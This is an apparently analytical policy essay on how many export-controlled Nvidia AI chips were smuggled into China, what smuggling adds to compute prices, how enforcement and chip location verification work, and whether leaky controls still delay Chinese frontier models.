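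Grunewald and Fist also checked three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of individual cards, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and the stock dealers advertise on one date isn't the same quantity as a year's imports, so the agreement with their simulation is only mild support for it.

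The China-focused publication ChinaTalk extended the count to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Epoch dates the article to April 2025, but that must be a mistake, because it accounts for the Super Micro allegations made public in March 2026. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025 alone, up 30% from the 240,000 it gave before the Super Micro indictment was taken into account.

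| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

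The brackets hold 90% intervals. Epoch compiled most of this comparison, including the conversion of CNAS's chips into H100e.

The estimates differ more over which chips were smuggled than over how many. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, each equivalent to less than a third of an H100. ChinaTalk used CNAS's chip count but treated every chip as an H100, which alone adds 37,000 H100 equivalents to its total. Epoch assumed fewer A100s than CNAS did.

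Estimates for 2025 depend on how many Blackwell chips were smuggled, since a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. Epoch estimates that Blackwells made up roughly half of the year's smuggled chips, citing the Super Micro indictment, the missing Megaspeed stock and the Financial Times report, which described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model. ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s, so Epoch's 2025 estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but over 50% higher in compute.

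All three intervals overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale calculation uses CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and their sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, part of that error carries over to Epoch's estimate. The day after publishing, Epoch added its smuggling figures to its dataset on who owns the world's AI chips, so adding smuggled chips to that dataset's total for China would count them twice.

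### Customs records, procurement records and officials' views

Government and trade records provide a check on estimates that rely on what dealers tell reporters. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the same average price per chip, those shipments would amount to about 440 more chips.

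The roughly 500 chips C4ADS found are a tiny fraction of any of the three estimates. But C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of procurement records, so its figures are a minimum for those particular routes. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, so even these small purchases matter for the aim of keeping chips from the military.

A comparison of customs records points to a much larger flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis of trade between Malaysia and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price and mix of chips that Epoch assumes for Super Micro, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

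Epoch claims only that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Adding the gap to the alleged cases could also count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and its missing chips may account for part of the gap. Still, the trade records are independent of journalists' and brokers' accounts, and they suggest that the smuggling is worth billions of dollars.

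Officials have said little in public about the total. Engadget, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that US officials now think China has smuggled more than 115,000 chips. Bloomberg had reported earlier that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could hold that many restricted Nvidia processors. The officials' figure is consistent with all three estimates, but because it is only a minimum, it does little to help readers choose between them.

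Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never got a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Large shipments to the region could therefore reflect remote access by Chinese companies as well as diversion of chips to China.

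Nvidia says it has followed the rules, and nobody has accused it of abetting smugglers. Officials argued that the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case obviously lacked the data-centre space for the servers it was ordering, but an Nvidia spokesperson answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company also says Chinese buyers don't need smuggled Nvidia hardware now that Huawei's chips have improved. That may be true of some buyers, but prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers reached China in two months of 2025.

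### What may have changed in 2026

None of the three estimates goes beyond December 2025, and smuggling may have risen or fallen since. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in 2025 to the H20 ban, which gave buyers a new reason to smuggle, and thinks the disruption of several large operations may since have reduced smuggling. The US government has also approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times. Companies that can get licensed H200s have less reason to buy smuggled ones. But the approvals don't cover Blackwell chips, which Epoch estimates already made up about half of what smugglers brought in during 2025.

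## What smuggling adds to the price of compute, and whether enforcement can add more

A Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip pays a margin to each middleman, and someone has to bear the risk that officials will seize the chips or prosecute the sellers. The buyer also usually gets no warranty or technical support from the manufacturer. The controls can therefore reduce how much compute a Chinese company gets for its money even when the chips get through, and officials can increase that effect by making smuggling riskier.

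### The price premium

Suppose a buyer has a budget B, the list price of a chip is p, and smugglers add a premium m, written as a fraction of the list price. Then

number of chips = B / (p × (1 + m))

Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 50% to 100% above the manufacturer's price. At a list price of $40,000, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, compared with about 16,700 at a 50% premium and 12,500 at a 100% premium.

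Epoch lists both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for only two deals, and their premiums fall on either side of that range. In one, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of 106%. In the other, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. The resale prices per chip were much closer, at about $51,500 and $48,000. A third deal, for which Epoch has only the resale price, came to $50,000 a chip. So these buyers seem to have paid a fairly uniform price, and the premium varies mainly because the manufacturer's price was $25,000 a chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second. A few deals that brokers described to reporters can't establish a market average, but they suggest that the premium was well above a trivial amount.

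The premium reduces capacity by less when the rest of the data centre is counted, because buildings, cooling and electricity cost the same whether or not the chips are smuggled. If chips make up a fraction c of the total cost at list prices, a premium of m raises the total by a fraction c × m, and the same budget buys 1 / (1 + c × m) as much capacity as it would without the premium.

| Chips' share of the total cost | 28% premium | 50% premium | 100% premium |
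|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 67% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 74% | 59% |
| 50% | 88% | 80% | 67% |

The percentages show how much capacity the same budget still buys. If chips are half the total cost, a buyer still gets two-thirds of the capacity even when the chip price doubles. The loss is smaller for a company that smuggles only some of its chips. If a third of them cost double and the rest cost the list price, the average price per chip rises by a third.

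Missing warranties, however, raise the effective price of smuggled chips. If one chip in ten fails early and the buyer can't get a replacement, a 50% premium is effectively 67% for each chip that works.

China as a whole loses less than these figures imply, because some of the premium that data centre builders pay goes to Chinese dealers. A seized or broken chip, however, is a loss to both the builder and the dealer.

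### Whether rich buyers can ignore it

A large technology company may pay the premium. At 50%, 10,000 chips cost an extra $200 million, which such a company can afford if it wants the chips badly enough. The premium also attracts more smugglers. In each of the two deals above, the final price was at least $50 million higher than the manufacturer's.

Both points are true, but the premium measures scarcity. If anyone could enter the trade and obtain as many chips as they liked, smugglers would undercut one another until the premium only covered the cost of moving the chips. A premium that stays at 30% or more means that smuggling is expensive or risky, or that smugglers can't get enough chips. Rich buyers who pay it get fewer chips than an American competitor with the same budget, and they outbid start-ups and universities for the chips that arrive.

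The scarcity reply also has two weaknesses. AI chip prices rise during a global shortage too, so prices in China are best compared with second-hand prices for the same chips elsewhere in the same month. A premium also doesn't measure how many chips were sold, since a 50% premium is compatible with a large illegal trade if Chinese demand is even larger.

The price of smuggled chips also depends on what Chinese companies can buy legally. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, as Bloomberg's Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips holds up, the price of smuggled ones should rise even if enforcement doesn't change.

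### How enforcement raises the price

Enforcement could change how much leaks by raising the price of smuggled chips, though the futility argument usually treats leakage as fixed. Suppose a smuggler pays list price for every chip and loses a fraction q of them to seizures. To break even, the smuggler has to sell the rest at a premium of at least q / (1 − q) over list price. That minimum is 11% if officials seize one chip in ten and 43% if they seize three in ten.

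Applying the formula in reverse gives a rough upper limit on the share of stock smugglers were losing. A dealer who could make money at a 28% premium can't have been losing more than about 22%, and for a dealer charging a 106% premium the limit is about half. True losses were probably well below both figures, because the premium also has to cover transport, brokers' fees, profit and the risk of prison. Enforcement could therefore make smuggling much more expensive than it has been. Whether it does will depend on who checks the buyers and what happens when a check finds a problem.

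### Why sellers stop at the first buyer

Nvidia is paid when it first sells a chip, so it earns the same whether the chip stays in Malaysia or goes on to China. The smuggler's premium goes to people further down the supply chain. A seller that refuses a suspicious customer loses revenue. The loss is probably greatest for a reseller that depends on one large account, since Nvidia can often find another buyer when chips are short.

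The way chips are sold makes it easy for companies to overlook smuggling. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. Export law makes the problem worse because many of its requirements depend on what the seller knows, so a company that asks fewer questions has less to report.

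Sellers inspect some installations. According to Epoch AI, one broker told reporters that his $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia. But the visit was meant to ensure that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

Smuggled chips can be a small share of Nvidia's sales and still a large share of China's compute. By Epoch's central estimate, all smuggling together accounted for about 3% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, and about a third of China's. Nvidia plays down the problem. After a security firm reported finding restricted chips on Chinese networks in October 2026, a spokesperson said the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).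 That may well be right as a share of the company's worldwide sales.

### What prosecutions have stopped

BIS is the main check on sellers, but it has few resources and little information for tracking chips once they leave the first buyer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained" and says that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. It relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional checks abroad. Most of the chips are made outside the United States, so a diverted shipment may never pass through US customs.

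These methods have led to criminal cases. A broker has pleaded guilty in New York in the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, which supports part of the prosecutors' account. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports to China of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip related to the B200. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October US authorities arrested the man accused of smuggling $300 million worth of servers, who had allegedly used paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore.

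But a prosecution generally comes after the chips have reached China, where they stay. It can still close one supply line and make the next smuggler ask for more money.

Some chips evidently still get through. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS study of procurement and trade records, attributes the continuing supply partly to poor coordination between countries' enforcement systems. The evidence on the newest chips is thinner. The security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors through monitoring software that their operators had left exposed on internet addresses in China. Of these, 374 were Blackwells, including 32 B300s. Lava warned that hardware with a Chinese address may be elsewhere, and that its finding doesn't establish a violation. The finding is only a hint that recent arrests haven't cut off the newest models.

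Feldgoise says no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely, and that the aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. That makes sense if the known cases are typical, since two schemes account for most of the compute in Epoch's database. Breaking up large rings will achieve less if most smuggled chips travel in small, undetected batches.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that tries to move the checks to before the sale. The rule took effect three days later and requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion.

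The requirement doesn't apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), these must identify the parties, destination, product and quantity. For other buyers, BIS will consider how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a worse status under US export law, which gives host governments a reason to do some of the checking. Shortly beforehand, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

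The second part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or one of the other listed countries. TPP is the same measure of chip speed as in the January 2026 rule, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the advanced chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, that many would take more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS once set for large models. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

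A company can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever has the chips also needs a licence if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips arrive, even if that company played no part in importing them. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

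The most important change for smuggling may be to the seller's duties. Exporters must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sellers once gained from not asking, but they now take a legal risk if they sell without an answer.

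Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. It is therefore too early to tell how much smuggling the rule will prevent. Smugglers could move to countries where no licence is needed. BIS can add countries to the list, but it will often do so only after trade has shifted there. More applications will also add work for a bureau that was already short of resources.

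Lawyers also doubt parts of the rule's legal basis. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to extend its powers to remote access, and issued the rule although Congress had not done so. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that BIS treats some rental of compute to Chinese companies as having been illegal since October 2023, under wording that didn't mention rental. If a court rejects the parts about rental, the licences for the five countries could still stand, because they concern physical shipments, which BIS has long regulated. Those licences are also the part of the rule most directly relevant to smuggling.

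### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials or manufacturers check where a chip is after its sale. In the method researchers favour, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, in less than 30 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

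The chip also has to prove its identity, normally with a secret key stored inside it, because otherwise another device near the server could answer in its place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that companies could probably introduce such checks through software alone, at fairly low cost. The checks are less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and export officials only need to know which country a chip is in.

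Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared five ways of checking a chip's location by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Inspections by mail, inspections by video and inventory software all failed the security criterion. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and conditions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. That result is strong within the model, but it can't show how smugglers would respond to the checks. Feldgoise says the amount of smuggling the checks would deter is unknowable, and that timed signals have serious limitations.

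In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described proposed chip-tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, and he has nothing in writing. But the claim that tracking is infeasible became harder to defend on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, as IANS reports in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

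A better objection is that a chip's location reveals too little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This seriously limits what tracking can do about remote access, but it matters much less for smuggling, where the violation is moving the chip to China.

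Tracking also produces only leads, which somebody has to investigate. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may have broken or lost its connection. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions, and whether they will damage foreign customers' trust in American technology. Technical controls probably can't substitute for enforcement. If BIS can't afford to follow up the leads it already has, more leads will mainly help it choose which ones to pursue first.

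Offline licensing would go further by controlling whether a chip runs. In principle, each chip would need a digitally signed permit, valid for a limited time or amount of computation, and would stop working or slow down when the permit ran out. The idea is called "offline" because the owner could load a new permit without connecting the chip to the internet. A smuggler could still deliver the chip, but buyers would presumably pay much less for one that would expire.

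This method is hard to secure because the chip has to enforce the permit against its own owner, who can open it and has a strong incentive to tamper with it. Engineers would need to build the protection into the hardware, so the method would do little about chips already sold. It would also give whoever signs the permits power over data centres in friendly countries, and some customers there might prefer a Chinese chip that the US government could not switch off. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

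### The Chip Security Act

Location verification is closer to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

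Support for the bill grew after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, following reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, along with two other bills restricting chip sales and chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

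The bill leaves much to the Commerce Department, which could choose timed signals but could also accept on-site audits. Eastland's account of the final measure mentions "inventory monitoring" as an alternative to location tracking, but CSET's researchers judged inventory tools not secure enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An audit that the owner can predict is much less likely to reveal missing chips.

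The March version also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets it require only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. If Congress kept that timetable and enacted the bill in December 2026, companies could keep shipping chips without such a mechanism until December 2027.

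## Whether leaky controls still hold back the training of frontier models

Higher chip prices help the United States keep its lead only if they make Chinese models worse or delay them. A lab that pays smugglers a 50% premium might still train a model as good as the best American one and finish it in the same month. Two of the controls' aims, delaying China and limiting the size of its clusters, concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. There is more evidence about delay than about cluster size, because anyone can test a finished model but few outsiders see the cluster that trained it.

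### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed official measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

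CAISI scored V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each problem j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the problem is

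p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given problem. V4 Pro scored 800, while two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 999 and 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about twelve times as high as V4 Pro's. CAISI found that V4 Pro was closest in performance to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

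The choice of tests matters more than the statistical error, which is under 30 points for V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models only two months old. CAISI fixed its selection in advance and included two benchmarks whose problems aren't public, so developers would have had trouble preparing for them. A single figure in months also doesn't show how much the gap varies between fields. On one of the non-public benchmarks, which tests rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

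The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a growing lag, but noted that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. CAISI's text gives no rate of change, so the evaluation doesn't support the more specific claim that the lag grows by about three months a year.

Other measurements don't settle the trend either. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in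 March. But a small gap in scores can take a long time to close, especially if the test has few problems hard enough to separate the best models.

Chinese labs may take longer to match the best current American model than they took to match older ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), finds that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, matched what American models had achieved roughly four and a half to five months earlier. But on the analyst's trend lines, Chinese labs would take about nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The second figure is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is closer to the delay that export controls aim to lengthen.

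### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4. Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish their models, checked the documentation of thousands of models in May 2026 and noted that DeepSeek had never confirmed widespread reports that it trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

DeepSeek seems to have tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that V4 came late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend chips, and partly because the company changed how it made decisions. 36Kr also described a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, and quoted an insider who said DeepSeek was then having to adapt to different chips. The sources are anonymous, however, and don't say outright that the chips caused the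 failure.

According to ChinaTalk, the finished version of DeepSeek's V4 probably still relied on Nvidia chips. *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), claims that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips and chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company. It cites Huawei's confirmation that Ascend clusters had supported the model, but Huawei may only have meant that the clusters ran V4 after it was trained.

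Before DeepSeek released its new model, a senior US official told Reuters that the company had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the official believed were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If the location is right, the chips were almost certainly smuggled, since Washington had not approved Blackwell exports to China.

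On 12 November 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His method relies on the random numbers that software puts into a model before training. A chip splits the work of generating them among its processing units, and the number of units determines where each value lands. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which the first of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Some starting values survive training, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text, and DePue searched for the chip layout that would reproduce them.

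DePue selected 469 rows of numbers from V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, and a physical B300, one of the Blackwell chips, exactly reproduced 445 of them. An H100 could not, but for DeepSeek's earlier V3 the result was the reverse. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time.

That is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells when it set up V4 Flash. The evidence is weaker for V4 Pro, the version CAISI tested, because DePue did not confirm its match on a physical chip. He also couldn't rule out a specially configured AMD chip, though he thinks it very unlikely. A company can also generate the starting values on one machine and train on another. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the physical tests, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình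 AI*, a Vietnamese report on the study.

The numbers also don't show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad lawfully. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified that these companies' foreign subsidiaries may even have been able to buy the chips until BIS clarified its rules on 31 May 2026 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). So DePue's work makes it likely that DeepSeek got round the intent of the controls, but only the official's unpublished evidence points to smuggling.

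### Miller's verdict and what has happened since

In July 2025 the historian Chris Miller concluded that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models. His AI Frontiers essay, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, relied mainly on benchmarks, which showed that Chinese labs had been at worst close behind American ones for three years. He quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who complained that money had never been his problem but the ban on chips was. Miller thought the results mattered more. He also acknowledged that bigger American clusters might widen the gap over the following year or two.

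In his essay, Miller judges the two sets of controls by different standards. For chipmaking equipment, he asks what SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have produced with the machines it couldn't buy. For chips, he compares Chinese models with American ones. That comparison can show that the gap is small, but not that the controls did little, because without them Chinese labs might have closed the gap or gone ahead. The DeepSeek models that impressed him in early 2025 were also trained on H800s, which the first rules allowed, so their quality is weak evidence about the effects of a chip shortage.

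Some later evidence counts against his conclusion. DeepSeek apparently lost months moving towards Huawei chips. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu, another leading Chinese lab, had delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. According to the same article, Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

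Still, nine months is within the range that Epoch AI has observed since 2023, and Kimi K3 had come closer than that in July. Miller is still right if "seriously" means by years, but his verdict now looks too confident if several months count. The good performance of the 2026 models doesn't support it, because DePue's findings suggest that several of them were trained on chips that the controls were supposed to withhold.

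### How a shortage of compute turns into a delay

A lab with too few chips can wait for better methods that need less compute. Suppose training a model takes C operations today, and improved methods divide that requirement by g every year. After t years the same capability takes C / g^t operations. A lab that can afford only C / k, a k-th of what the leader used, gets there when g^t = k, which gives

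t = ln k / ln g

Published estimates of g range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The second column of the table gives the delay for a tenfold deficit (k = 10).

| Yearly efficiency gain, g | Delay from a tenfold deficit | Extra delay if China lost a third of its compute | Deficit that would produce an eight-month lag |
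|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 4.4 months | 2.1-fold |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.2 months | 15-fold |

The third column shows roughly how much delay smuggling has undone. By Epoch's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Without them, China's deficit would have been one and a half times as large, adding one to four months to the delay. For a lab that depended on smuggled chips for half its compute, losing them would add two to eight months.

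Nobody can infer the size of the compute deficit from CAISI's eight-month lag. As the last column shows, that lag is consistent with a lab having half its rivals' compute or a fifteenth of it, depending on g.

The formula also holds the poorer lab's compute fixed, although chips keep arriving. If that lab's compute triples every year, the divisor becomes ln(3g), and at g = 3 a tenfold deficit delays the lab by about 13 months instead of 25. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the lab learns of each improvement immediately. American companies keep many of their methods secret, and finding new ones takes experiments, which need chips. A lab short of compute may therefore have a lower g than its rivals and wait longer than the table shows.

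The deficit still matters when methods improve quickly (a high g), because the leader can use the better methods too. Fast progress lets the lab with less compute match an old model sooner, but the leader gets further ahead in each month of the delay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3* when he wrote that "the months are denser now". His median guess was that Kimi K3 was six months behind.

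### Why the controls don't explain the whole lag

Chinese labs would probably have had less compute than American ones even without export controls, because they have less money. In congressional testimony, the researcher Kyle Chan attributed their compute shortage to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, roughly 4.5 times Alibaba's planned yearly average. If training compute differed by the same ratio, the formula would give a lag of ten months at g = 6, longer than the one CAISI measured. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the role of money, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to budget for them.

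DeepSeek's situation has changed since Liang said money was no problem. By April 2026 it was seeking outside investors to train bigger models and keep its staff, according to the reporting that ChinaTalk translated. It had postponed work on image and video generation because it lacked compute and cash. It had also lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, and better access to chips would not necessarily have kept them.

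Other factors shorten the lag and so hide some of the effect of the controls. A follower knows which approaches worked and can read the methods that leading labs publish. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and this saves compute because the other developer has already done the compute-heavy exploration. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several of the Chinese labs deny relying on it. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's models clearly helped Moonshot's Kimi K3 but was nowhere near the whole explanation, and people outside Moonshot probably can't be more precise than that.

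Release dates distort the comparison too. If American labs spend longer testing finished models for safety before release, the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates. In the autumn of 2026, American companies were also strengthening their defences against distillation while Chinese labs were losing rented chips. Even if the lag has grown to nine months, nobody can yet tell how much each of these two changes contributed to the increase.

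The controls have probably delayed Chinese frontier models by some months, and leakage has shortened the delay without removing it. The complaints of Chinese executives, the trouble at DeepSeek and Zhipu, and the arithmetic all support this conclusion. A delay of years is hard to reconcile with the measured lag, which has stayed under one year for most of the period since 2023.

### When smuggled chips make a cluster

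A training run needs chips that can work together, as well as enough total compute. One benchmark is Colossus, the cluster xAI built in Memphis. In March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s.

| Chips | H100e | Compared with Colossus in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All smuggled by the end of 2025, Epoch's low figure | 290,000 | 1.5 times |
| Epoch's median | 660,000 | 3.3 times |
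| Epoch's high figure | 1.6 million | 8 times |
| Alleged Super Micro diversion | 141,000 | 0.7 times |
| Alleged Megaspeed diversion | 111,000 | 0.6 times |
| Planned for data centres in western China | 115,000, if all are H100s or H200s | 0.6 times |

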